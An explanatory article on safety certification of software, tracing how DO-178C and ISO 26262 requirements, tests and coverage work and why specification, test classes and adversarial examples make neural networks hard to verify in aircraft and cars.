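# Why requirements-based verification breaks down for neural networks

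## How does requirements-based verification work for ordinary software?

Engineers use requirements-based verification to show that safety-critical software does its job. They write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, test the code against the requirement, and check that the tests together exercised all of the code. DO-178C sets out the method for aircraft software, and ISO 26262 does so for electronic systems and their software in road vehicles. Neither standard was designed for neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from a programmer's instructions. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists traceability and coverage among the points where neural networks do not fit the aviation rules.

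### Assurance levels and objectives

RTCA, an American body that writes aviation standards, published the first DO-178 in 1982. A joint committee of RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, finished the current revision, DO-178C, in November 2011. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the reasoning behind the standard, describes DO-178C as an update of the 1992 revision, DO-178B, rather than a rewrite, so older explanations of the method remain largely valid.

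The European aviation regulator, EASA, accepts DO-178C as a basis for approving software. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* divides the guidance into objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence. An objective is one thing the developer has to show. For example, Table A-3 in the annex lists seven objectives for high-level requirements, including that they comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and are verifiable. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) reproduces this table from a working project, with a status for each objective.

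Developers must meet the standard's objectives, but they may propose other activities for doing so, subject to the regulator's approval. For that reason, Holloway and Graydon left activities almost entirely out of their reconstruction of the standard's argument.

How many objectives apply depends on the software's assurance level, which safety engineers set by assessing the worst effect a failure of the software could have on the aircraft. *DO-178C Guidance*, by the testing-tool vendor Rapita Systems, matches levels to effects. The coverage column below follows *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide to DO-178B. DO-178C keeps the same three coverage measures.

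| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement, every outcome of every decision, and each condition's own effect on its decision (MC/DC) |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No coverage of code; tests must still cover the high-level requirements |
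| E | No safety effect | No objectives apply |

Under ISO 26262, engineers identify a vehicle's hazards, such as following another car too closely, rate the risk of each, and write a safety goal to counter it (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*). The rating, called the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), runs from A (lowest) to D (highest). Every requirement derived from the goal inherits its level, including the requirements on the software. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 methods in Part 6 of the standard, which covers software. These range from coding guidelines to unit tests, and the ASIL determines how strongly the standard recommends each one.

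Both standards rely on rigorous development rather than on measuring how often the software fails. According to Salay and Czarnecki, the principle behind ISO 26262 is that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. DO-178C also sets levels of rigour, but Holloway and Graydon found that in many places neither it nor its companion volume of explanations gives a reason why a particular set of objectives is enough. Where no reason is recorded, it is hard to prove that a new method achieves as much as the one it would replace.

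### From a requirement to a line of code

Take an invented cockpit warning that should sound when the aircraft is low and is either slow or has its landing gear up. The system requirement, written for the aircraft as a whole, might read:

- **SYS-7.** The aircraft shall warn the crew when it is near the ground at too low a speed or with the landing gear up.

This leaves open what "near" and "too low" mean. Software engineers settle that in a high-level requirement, which states what the software must do without saying how:

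- **HLR-12.** The software shall turn the warning on when height above ground is below 500 feet and either airspeed is below 120 knots or the landing gear is up. Otherwise it shall turn the warning off.

The second sentence matters. Without it, no requirement would forbid a warning that sounded all the time. Low-level requirements then add enough detail for a programmer to write the code directly:

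- **LLR-31.** Set `low` to true if `height_ft` is less than 500, and to false otherwise.
- **LLR-32.** Set `slow` to true if `speed_kt` is less than 120, and to false otherwise.
- **LLR-33.** Set `warn` to the value of `low` and (`slow` or `gear_up`).

In Ada, a programming language common in avionics, the result is three lines:

```
low  := height_ft < 500;              -- LLR-31
slow := speed_kt < 120;               -- LLR-32
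warn := low and (slow or gear_up);    -- LLR-33
```

The comments record the traceability. The last line traces up to LLR-33, then to HLR-12 and then to SYS-7, and the same links run downwards. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that a DO-178C project must produce this trace data among its records. Engineers follow the links down from the requirements to find any that nobody implemented, and up from the code to find any line that nobody asked for. Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012), a slide deck from an avionics maker, states that the software should implement its requirements "and nothing else".

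Some software requirements don't come from a higher-level requirement. For example, the designers might decide that the software must read the speed sensor twenty times a second, which SYS-7 doesn't specify. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and one of its objectives requires the developer to send such requirements to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Holloway and Graydon point out that DO-178C takes the system requirements and the safety assessment as given, so software could satisfy the standard and still do harm if SYS-7 were wrong.

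### Deriving the tests

A requirements-based test takes both its input and its expected output from a requirement. The tester reads HLR-12 and LLR-33, picks a situation, and works out what the warning should do before running anything. Four situations make a useful set:

| Test | Low | Slow | Gear up | Expected warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten gear | yes | no | yes | on |
| Cruise | no | no | yes | off |
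| Normal approach | yes | no | no | off |
| Slow approach | yes | yes | no | on |

These four tests achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which DO-178C requires at Level A. A condition is a true-or-false expression with no logical operator inside it, such as `slow`. A decision is an expression built from conditions, such as the right-hand side of the last line of code. MC/DC requires the tests to use every entry and exit point of the program, give every condition and decision both values, and show that each condition independently affects its decision. In the basic form of MC/DC, the tester shows this independent effect with a pair of tests in which only that condition changes and the decision's outcome changes with it.

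The table contains such a pair for each condition. "Forgotten gear" and "cruise" differ only in whether the aircraft is low, and the warning changes from on to off. "Forgotten gear" and "normal approach" differ only in the gear, and the warning again changes from on to off. "Normal approach" and "slow approach" differ only in speed, and the warning changes from off to on. If the programmer had left `slow` out of the line, the "slow approach" test would have failed.

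Three conditions have eight combinations, so four tests are half as many as trying them all. The reduction grows quickly with the number of conditions, because MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for n conditions, while trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report that most logical expressions in Level A software from five airborne systems had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Trying every combination of 36 conditions at a hundred tests a second would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

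A test set that achieves MC/DC can still miss errors. If the tester replaces "cruise" with a test in which the aircraft is high and slow with its gear down, the set still achieves MC/DC, because the new test pairs with "slow approach" to demonstrate `low`. But if the programmer had misplaced the brackets and written `(low and slow) or gear_up`, the altered set would pass and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty line too, even though the warning would sound throughout every cruise. The original set would catch the fault with its "cruise" test. Both sets score 100%, so whether testing finds the fault depends on how well the tester thought about the requirement.

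Tests also need inputs close to each threshold. Hayhurst and colleagues describe an output that should switch on above 2,500 feet. Tests at 25 and 32,000 feet satisfy MC/DC, but they would also pass if the programmer had typed 10,000 instead. Tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 feet would show whether the threshold is correct. For the warning, the corresponding tests of LLR-31 use 499, 500 and 501.

DO-178C also expects robustness tests, which feed the software abnormal inputs. If a failed height sensor sends −1 in cruise, with the gear up, the code treats the aircraft as low and sounds the warning. HLR-12 does not cover a failed sensor, so the tester has no expected output to compare with and reports the gap to whoever wrote the requirement. Writing tests from requirements exposes gaps in the requirements as well as faults in the code.

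### A branch that nobody asked for

Suppose now that a programmer, tired of the noise in the hangar, adds three lines after the others:

```
if maintenance_mode then
   warn := False;
end if;
```

No requirement mentions a maintenance mode, so no test switches it on, and all the tests pass. A coverage tool, which records what code runs during testing, shows that the tests executed four of the program's five executable statements, all but `warn := False`. Statement coverage is 80%, and at Level C or above the team has to explain why that line never ran.

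Hayhurst and colleagues list the four explanations that the standard allows: inadequate tests, inadequate requirements, dead code and deactivated code. Dead code has no function in the aircraft, so the team removes it. Deactivated code is kept on purpose for another configuration, and the developer must show that it is harmless in this one. If the airline does want a maintenance mode, somebody writes the requirement, the safety assessors consider whether a switch that silences a ground warning is acceptable, and a tester derives a test from the requirement.

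The team may not look at the code, write a test that turns `maintenance_mode` on, observe silence, and record a pass. Coverage would rise to 100%, but the test would not show whether the code meets its requirements, because the expected result came from the code itself. Under RTCA's guidance, which Hayhurst and colleagues quote, tests written from the code do not meet the objective. Such tests cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement, because there is no code for it from which to write a test.

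Hayhurst and colleagues call coverage "a measure, not a method or a test". It shows how thorough the requirements-based tests were and helps to reveal functions that no requirement describes. The tester cannot do this from the requirements alone, because two programmers can write different code for the same low-level requirement. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski, a certification specialist, adds that testing has to stop somewhere and that coverage gives industry and regulators an agreed stopping point.

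Coverage finds extra behaviour only in code that the tests did not run. If the programmer had changed the first line to `low := height_ft < 500 - 400 * flap_fault`, and `flap_fault` were zero in every test, every coverage measure would still read 100%, but the warning height would drop to 100 feet whenever a flap failed. The defence against this is a reviewer who compares the line with LLR-31 and sees that it does something else, which requires code that a person can read.

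### What a neural network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in layers. A typical layer multiplies its input list x by a table of numbers W, adds a list b, and replaces any negative result with zero, which is written max(0, Wx + b). Each layer's output is the next layer's input, and the last layer usually leaves out the max. The numbers in W and b are the weights, though engineers often call those in b biases.

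The cockpit warning makes a very small network. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and compute:

- p = max(0, 2·low + slow + gear_up − 2)
- q = max(0, 2·low + slow + gear_up − 3)
- warn = p − q

When the aircraft is on a low approach with its gear still up, the weighted sum is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, so p is 1, q is 0, and the warning is 1 (on). In cruise the sum is 1, p and q are both 0, and the warning stays off. When the aircraft is low and slow with its gear up, the sum is 4, p is 2, q is 1, and the warning is again 1. The network gives the same output as the line of Ada for all eight input combinations, but no part of it corresponds to the word "or".

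Here a person worked out the weights, but in practice a training program sets them. Engineers collect examples with the right answer attached, and the program repeatedly runs the network on them, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Aviation networks, which do jobs such as spotting runway debris in camera images, have far too many weights for anyone to choose by hand. After training, the developers can freeze the weights and install the network. Running it on new inputs is then called inference. Dmitriev and colleagues restrict their analysis to networks with frozen weights. A system that kept learning in flight would be harder to verify, because the program in the aircraft would no longer be the one the engineers tested.

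At inference, a frozen network is ordinary deterministic code. It multiplies, adds and compares in a fixed order, and the same input gives the same output every time. Critics who call neural networks "probabilistic" or "non-deterministic" often blur this point. Training usually involves chance, and an accuracy figure is a statistic about a collection of inputs, but a frozen network that misses the debris in one runway image out of a thousand will miss it in that same image every time. However, processors that add numbers in parallel can produce tiny rounding differences between runs, as they can for any numerical software, and some networks draw random numbers on purpose when they run. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* makes use of the determinism of frozen networks.

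*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a method that runs a trained network on every point of a discretised input space, compares each output with reference tables, and stores every deviation. The stored deviations are only useful if the network makes the same errors in service.

The trouble with neural networks therefore lies elsewhere, in the links that carried the cockpit warning from SYS-7 to a tested line of code. None of them is safe to assume for a trained network:

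- Somebody can write down the required behaviour, as HLR-12 does.
- Engineers know which inputs the software must handle, and can sort them into classes so that one test stands for many.
- The requirement settles the correct output of each test before the test runs.
- Passing the tests is good evidence that the software meets the requirement, including on inputs that nobody tried.
- Each requirement leads to particular lines of code, and each line leads back to a requirement.
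- Engineers can check any data file that changes the software's behaviour, value by value.
- Tests that exercise all the code have also exercised the software's behaviour.
- Behaviour that nobody asked for leaves a trace that a reviewer or a coverage tool can find.
- Building the software again from the same materials gives the same behaviour.

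## Can the required behaviour of a neural network be written down?

For some tasks it can. For the tasks that most often call for a neural network, such as recognising objects in camera images, engineers can write the first line of the specification and then get stuck. Take a car that must not hit people. Its high-level requirement might read:

- **HLR-20.** The software shall detect every pedestrian within 10 metres of the vehicle.

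This requirement looks as sound as HLR-12, the one for the cockpit warning. It traces back to an obvious hazard, and every reader knows what it means. The difficulty is in writing the low-level requirement. For the cockpit warning, "below 500 feet" became a comparison between two numbers, which a programmer could type in. The pedestrian software receives an image as a grid of numbers for each pixel's brightness and colour, so a low-level requirement would have to state which grids contain a pedestrian.

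Salay and Czarnecki try defining a pedestrian as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing. This rule covers most pedestrians, but it leaves out someone in a wheelchair, someone who has lost an arm, and someone standing with their head behind a road sign. It also includes shop mannequins. Adding clauses would handle these cases but leave others. Nobody can define a leg or a head in pixels either, so each refinement replaces one undefined word with several. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

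### The argument from refinement

Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues based an argument about the standard on this difficulty in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012). They worked for TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, and for the car-parts supplier Bosch. Salay and Czarnecki later developed the argument for machine learning.

The V-model is the development process that ISO 26262 uses as its reference. Engineers work down the left side of the V, refining safety goals into system requirements, software requirements, a design and code. Each level is the specification for the next. They work up the right side by testing each level against its specification. They verify a step by showing that the lower level neither contradicts the level above nor adds behaviour to it.

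That check works only if the upper level defines an output for every input, because otherwise the engineers have nothing to compare with for some inputs. Salay and Czarnecki therefore read the V-model as assuming complete specifications, and find the same assumption in aviation. The wording they quote from ISO 26262 is looser, since it requires the specification of a software unit to describe the unit's behaviour "to the level of detail necessary" for implementation.

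For anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control, engineers get from one level to the next using physical models of the vehicle, which Spanfelner and colleagues consider complete enough to yield full technical specifications. For object recognition, engineers have only samples, such as images labelled with the right answer. Salay and Czarnecki attribute this to "pedestrian" being a human category, and they cite evidence that rules can define such categories only in part, with examples supplying the rest.

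If so, the chain breaks between the system's safety requirements and the software requirements. Engineers can still verify everything below the break, but this only shows that general-purpose parts work, such as that the neurons add and multiply correctly. It doesn't show whether the network recognises pedestrians. Spanfelner and colleagues concluded that developers would have to test the finished system statistically and accept a small remaining rate of failures.

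The claim about human categories is the weakest premise, because it is empirical and not a theorem. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, wrote only that perception "may be inherently unspecifiable". But the argument still holds if the premise is only that nobody has found a specification yet, because a developer needs an actual specification to get approval.

A better option is to change the requirement. "Detect every obstacle within 10 metres" covers pedestrians too, and engineers can specify it in terms of what radar and laser sensors measure. Salay and Czarnecki propose a checkpoint at the start of each project, where a team must program a function if it can specify the function completely and a programmed version would be acceptable. Changing the requirement does not always work, because a car that cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles must still identify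 which one is a person.

### The gap belongs to the task

Engineers who write rules by hand face the same gap as those who train a network, so this argument doesn't depend on weights or training. Spanfelner and colleagues name machine learning as just one way of generalising from samples, and their main examples don't use it. In one, an emergency brake relies on radar, and its designers decide that certain reflections count as vehicles. A drink can or a drain cover may produce similar reflections, which makes the car brake unnecessarily.

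Even a complete specification can fail to match what people want. Spanfelner and colleagues describe an airbag whose designers had defined an accident as a certain acceleration. A pothole produced the same acceleration, so the airbag fired as specified, and a crash followed.

The airbag's designers had a rule on paper, so a reviewer could have asked, before anyone wrote code, what else might cause that acceleration. The pedestrian detector is specified only by samples, so there is no rule to question until after training. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) makes this point with an older formula from requirements engineering, D, S ⊨ R. R is what people want to be true in the world, S is what the machine must do, and D is a set of assumptions about the world. The formula means that S guarantees R as long as D holds. According to the paper, learned behaviour depends implicitly on assumptions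 about the training data. The radar brake's designers could at least write down their assumption that vehicles reflect in a certain way.

Software written by AI agents has the same two weak points, which *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes as a gap between what people intend and what they put in the requirements, and a gap between the assumed environment and the real one.

Some networks do have a complete specification. If engineers train a network to reproduce a table or a physics formula, the table or formula gives the correct output for every input it covers. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are the best-known example. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a more recent one, a compact network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can do the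 same job but needs far more computation. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, agreed with Collins on a way to show that the network complies with the rules, at Level D.

| Function | What fixes the correct output | Does it cover every input? |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit warning | HLR-12 | Yes |
| Recommended cruising altitude | The algorithm that the network replaces | Yes |
| Airbag | A threshold on acceleration | Yes, but it sometimes gives an answer nobody wants |
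| Radar emergency brake | Assumptions about which reflections are vehicles | Only as far as the assumptions hold |
| Pedestrian detection | Human judgement, image by image | No |

### Training data as a specification

The examples a network learns from are not a complete specification of its behaviour, because they define the right output only for the inputs they include. A requirement such as HLR-12 defines the right output at 347 feet whether or not anybody tests that height.

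Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a straight line fitted to samples from a sine curve. Suppose all the samples lie between x = 0 and x = 0.5. The line y = x passes within 0.03 of every sample, so it looks like an excellent model. But at x = 3.14 the line gives 3.14, while the sine curve gives almost exactly 0. This error can't be detected from the samples, and changing the line's slope would not turn it into a sine curve.

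The examples may also be unrepresentative. Dangerous situations are rare, so a collection that mirrors ordinary driving contains few of them. A network can learn details that happen to appear with pedestrians in the training images. Traffic can change after the engineers finish collecting examples. Spanfelner and colleagues note that even thousands of hours of recorded driving cover only a small part of all possible situations. Salay and Czarnecki observe that a trained network is "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, so its success on that set does not independently verify it.

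Salay and colleagues also give the best reply to this case. The examples are not a specification, but engineers can write a specification for the examples. An invented one might read:

- **DR-4.** At least 2% of the training images with pedestrians shall show a person in a wheelchair.

A reviewer can check this by counting, and can trace it up to HLR-20 and the hazard behind it. Coverage of the kinds of input is then used in place of completeness, much as it is when testers choose a set of tests. Salay and Czarnecki redrafted one of ISO 26262's clauses along these lines. Their version requires a data specification for a learned component as well as the strongest partial specification of its behaviour, and the data must include more examples where the risk is higher. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's guidance for machine learning similarly expects developers to define requirements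 for the completeness, accuracy and labelling of their data and then to verify the data against them.

The reply brings back a written requirement that can be checked, but the requirement covers the training data instead of the software. A team could fully satisfy DR-4 and still produce a network that misses wheelchairs at dusk.

The FAA gives data a larger role. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it holds that the modelling data specify the expected output and must cover the whole range of valid inputs. This is reasonable for the cruising-altitude network, because engineers can run the older algorithm to get the correct answer for any input they choose. No such source of answers exists for street scenes, and no team could collect enough scenes to cover the range.

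### Partial specifications

A specification can be useful without settling every case. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one allows one or more. A partial specification still constrains the output for every input, including inputs that nobody collected.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest requiring anything the network calls a pedestrian to be less than 8 feet tall. This is a necessary condition, so software can use it to reject false detections. The figure is a judgement, and a year earlier Salay and colleagues had put it at 9 feet. The rule about two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is a sufficient condition, because nearly everything that satisfies it is a pedestrian. To avoid the grounding problem, Salay and Czarnecki suggest expressing such a rule as a wire-frame model of the body that software can match against an image. Engineers have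 to train part of that model from examples too.

Under an invariance requirement, shifting an image one pixel to the right should not change the network's answer from "pedestrian" to something else. Formally, if g is the shift and F is the network, then F(g(x)) = F(x) for every image x. Engineers can check this on any image without knowing what it shows. But the formula is too strict, because applying it a thousand times would require the answer "pedestrian" even after the pedestrian has been shifted out of a thousand-pixel-wide image. The requirement needs a condition such as "as long as the pedestrian remains in view", which again depends on the undefined word "pedestrian".

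**Monotonic responses.** If a network estimates a car's stopping distance from its speed and the grip of the road, the estimate must never fall as speed rises on the same road. A tester who sees estimates of 41 metres at 80 km/h and 39 metres at 81 km/h knows that the network violates this requirement, without knowing either true distance. Such requirements suit inputs with a natural order, such as speed, height or temperature. They are of little use for raw images, because a pixel's brightness has no such ordered relationship to whether the image shows a pedestrian.

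Salay and Czarnecki also list rules about context, such as that a person near the road matters more than one far from it, or that a human shape in a shop window is probably a mannequin. They include statistical rules too. For instance, if the heights of the detected pedestrians drift away from the known distribution of human heights, something has gone wrong, even if no single detection is provably false.

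Engineers can generate extra training images from an invariance, penalise violations of these constraints during training, check the trained network against them, and monitor whether it meets them on the road. Salay and Czarnecki also describe a fallback in which the car treats any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian when the network's confidence is low.

However, a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image would satisfy the height limit, every invariance and monotonicity, which are the constraints that engineers find easiest to write. Only a sufficient condition, which states when the network must answer "pedestrian", excludes such a network, and sufficient conditions are the ones that have the grounding problem.

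### Requirements relative to human performance

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay et al., 2022) shows how to write a testable requirement for image recognition without defining the object. The requirement is that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the network's either. The main work is measuring how much an image can change before it affects people's decisions.

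They began with 50 ways of altering an image from two public software collections. Of these, 45 matched an entry in a checklist of hazards for computer vision, and 31 of the 45 could vary smoothly in strength. They used eight: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, random noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change. The same brightness setting can ruin one picture and improve another, so they measured each change with a score, Δv, rather than by its setting. The score runs from 0 for a change that people cannot see, or that improves the picture, to nearly 1 for one that destroys almost all the visual information.

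About 2,000 people, recruited online, then saw images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether there was a car in them. For each kind of change, the researchers made 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged every image. The researchers sorted the answers by Δv and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. For frost, this was 0.84. The requirement that follows is one that an engineer can test:

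- When frost changes the images by a Δv of no more than 0.84, the network shall recognise cars at least as accurately as it does in the original images.

A second type of requirement concerns consistency instead of accuracy. For image changes within this requirement's own limit (0.91 for frost), the network's answers on altered images must match its answers on the originals as often as they do when the change is very slight. This requirement doesn't need labelled images.

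Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some of the failures were small. With random noise, the accuracy of a widely used network called ResNet50 fell only from 99.53% to 99.08%. The pass mark was strict, because the loss of accuracy plus a margin for uncertainty had to be zero or less, so even a network that lost no accuracy would usually have failed. The larger drops came on a set of small, blurry pictures, where a change of contrast reduced one network's accuracy from 99.4% to 91.3%. All the networks date from 2022 or earlier, and their developers had not trained them on the full range of changes, so the scores are no guide to what current networks could achieve.

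This requirement has three weaknesses. It compares a network with itself, so a poor network can pass. In an example from Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 classifies a third of the images correctly both before and after a change in brightness, and it meets the accuracy requirement. The requirement also concerns averages, so it doesn't specify the right answer for any single image. Finally, the limits hold only for the kind of image that people judged. For frost on the small pictures, the limit was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A carmaker would have to repeat the experiment for each task and type of camera, though Hu and colleagues argue that this costs much less than labelling a training set.

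Recent work has not closed the gap. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes requirements engineering for machine learning as immature, with little evidence about which methods work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda from October, calls specification a persistent bottleneck because safety requirements are scattered across regulations, incident reports and unstated human expectations. It proposes that large general-purpose AI models draft requirements, which engineers would test for consistency, compare with evidence and review. This could well reveal more constraints like the height limit, but the reviewers would still have no definition of a pedestrian in pixels to check a draft against.

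## Which inputs must the network handle, and can they be sorted into test classes?

Engineers can list the conditions in which a network must work and sort them into classes such as rain, fog and dusk. It is harder to show that one test in a class represents the others. One test was enough for the cockpit warning because every height below 500 feet goes through the same comparison. But a network can give different answers for two photographs of the same pedestrian in the same rain, and engineers can't predict from any list of conditions which one it will get wrong.

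### Stating the conditions

HLR-20 requires the software to detect every pedestrian within 10 metres, but doesn't specify whether that includes fog, darkness or snow. Engineers settle this by defining the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system is meant to work. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation. Its definition includes weather, geography, time of day and features of the road and traffic. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* that EASA adopted nearly the same words but applied them to the machine-learning part of a system instead of the whole. An aircraft may therefore fly in conditions that its network is not meant to handle.

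ISO 34503, a newer road-vehicle standard, distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from the target operational domain, which is everything the system may meet in the real world. Nobody can fully specify the target domain, so designers choose an ODD as close to it as they can. They must also make sure the system does not operate outside the ODD.

Cappi and colleagues wrote an ODD for software that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. It starts with six ranges. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point, on a path that descends at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and lies within 4 degrees of the runway's centre line. The other three ranges limit how far its nose and wings may tilt or turn. Instruments can measure all six, so it is always clear whether an aircraft is within them.

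The team then had to narrow the domain. An object detector cannot tell which of two parallel runways the pilot has been cleared to use, so they allowed only one runway in the approach cone. They also required the runway to be fully visible and to have the usual striped markings at its threshold. They restricted the system to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, which produced their artificial training images, could not simulate bad weather or realistic nights. They later added a flight simulator that could, which made this restriction unnecessary. Limiting an ODD to conditions for which images are available is legitimate as long as the aircraft stays inside it, but a pilot is likely to want help most in the conditions that this one left out.

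### Turning conditions into a dataset

Since a network learns from examples, developers turn the ODD into requirements on the data. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, did this for a network that reads airport signs from a taxiing aircraft. Their datasets had to contain images from each of these classes:

| Condition | Classes |
|---|---|
| Airport | San Francisco, Boston, San Diego |
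| Weather | Fair, rain, snow, fog |
| Time of day | Dawn, morning, afternoon, dusk |
| Distance from sign | 10–12 m, 12–14 m, 14–16 m |
| Camera height | 1.0–1.3 m, 1.3–1.6 m, 1.6–1.9 m |
| Sideways offset | 0–0.7 m, 0.7–1.4 m, 1.4–2 m |

The images came from flight simulators. The developers tagged each image with its classes, and a tool linked the tags to the requirements and charted how many images each requirement had. Reviewers then checked a sample of the images against their tags. With these links, an engineer can find any class without images and any image without a requirement, which restores much of ordinary traceability.

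But the requirements cover each condition separately. Four well-chosen images could together include every class in the table, while the conditions combine in 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 ways. Some combinations, such as snow in San Diego, hardly matter. Others, such as fog at dusk from 16 metres, would worry a tester, but no row of the table requires them.

The sign classifier's table also has no row for a dirty or failing camera. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) groups ODD parameters into the environment, the operation of the aircraft, and the health of the system, which includes failing sensors. The table covers only the first two groups.

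### World conditions and pixels

An ODD describes the world, but an image network receives only pixel values. When Cappi and colleagues translated their ODD to the level of images, they started with the infinite set of all images a camera could see during landings at a very large number of runways. They called this definition unexploitable and looked for image properties that an engineer could check.

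Two standard matrices, one for the camera's position and direction and one for its lens, convert each runway corner's position into a position in the image. The six ranges therefore determine where in the image a runway can appear and how large it can look.

Weather is hard to express as measurable properties of an image. Cappi and colleagues suggest using ranges of brightness and contrast, with a written justification. But fog lowers contrast, and an image of a grey runway in grey countryside also has low contrast on a clear day. A contrast limit strict enough to exclude the fog would also exclude the clear-day image, which is inside the operational design domain (ODD).

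They also sorted the contents of an image by relevance. A runway must have four sides and certain markings, a control tower or tyre marks may help to identify it, and the colour of the surrounding fields should make no difference. Testers can vary the features in each group. However, the markings are invisible from a distance, where a stretch of motorway can look like a runway. The classes are also defined using words such as "runway" and "marking", so the grounding problem applies to them too.

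*How to design a dataset* compares artificial and real images and contains a good example of a condition nobody listed. In the real landing images, the runway tended to appear towards the bottom right, apparently because of where people mounted their cameras in the cockpit. The six ranges don't cover the camera's position, so a flight can satisfy all of them and still produce images unlike those in the training set.

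Kaakai and colleagues call the inputs that developers used in training in-sample data, and other inputs within the ODD, on which the network has to generalise, out-of-sample data. Their "novelty" category is awkward because it covers inputs that are inside the ODD as written but that the engineers would have excluded if they had described the ODD with one more parameter. In their example, the ODD of a network used during take-off consists of ranges for altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound). If the air is warmer than it was when the engineers collected the training data, both inputs can be within range while the network's response suits the cooler conditions in that data.

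A monitor that checks inputs against the ODD would not detect the warm air, because temperature is not one of the parameters. Kaakai and colleagues observe that if engineers could detect novelty during flight, they would already have added the relevant parameter. When the input is two numbers, a specialist might think of every relevant parameter. For camera images, candidates include the age of the asphalt, the angle of the sun and the make of the lens, and the list has no obvious end. The FAA uses the ODD to separate intended from unintended behaviour, so a missing parameter affects that distinction as well as the choice of tests.

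Kaakai and colleagues published their categories in 2023 as groundwork for an aviation standard on machine learning, but *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes the ODD as still poorly defined for machine-learning components. It also finds that the ODD's boundaries at the system level do not always match the boundaries in the data that are relevant to the network.

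### Equivalence classes and adversarial examples

Testers of ordinary software sort inputs into equivalence classes so that they have fewer to test. DO-178C defines such a class so that testing one value counts as testing the others. It calls for tests using valid classes and boundary values for numerical inputs, with invalid values added in the robustness tests. ISO 26262 recommends deriving unit tests from equivalence classes and boundary values at ASIL A, and highly recommends it from ASIL B upwards.

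Both techniques rely on how people write programs. In `low := height_ft < 500`, the same comparison gives the same result for heights of 200 and 300 feet. If one test passes, a reader of the code can explain why the other would pass too. Errors tend to occur at 500, where a programmer may have typed `<=` instead of `<`.

For a pedestrian detector, a tester might define the class "adult, daylight, dry road, 5 to 10 metres away". Researchers have known since 2013 that, for many image networks, they can take a photograph that passes and alter it so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network gives a wrong answer. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. It belongs to the same class as the original photograph under any description that a person would write, even though the network fails on it.

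A small calculation shows how this can happen. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. Suppose a neuron multiplies each number, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Now change every number by 1/255, which is one step of brightness, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. All the changes push the sum the same way:

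150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the direction of each change is random instead, the changes mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.015. The deliberate pattern has 388 times the effect (the square root of 150,528), although neither is visible. Real networks have unequal weights and many layers, but they are made of such sums, and an attacker can calculate which direction to change each pixel. A tester who adds random noise to images can therefore pass a network that fails on a calculated change.

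Adversarial examples undermine the equivalence class even if nobody attacks a runway camera pixel by pixel and such patterns are very unlikely to arise by chance. Their rarity is a fair reason not to treat every adversarial example as a likely accident, but a tester still needs a reason to think that untested members of the class behave like the tested one. Failures also occur without calculated patterns. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, ordinary changes of contrast that didn't affect people's judgement reduced one network's accuracy by 8 points.

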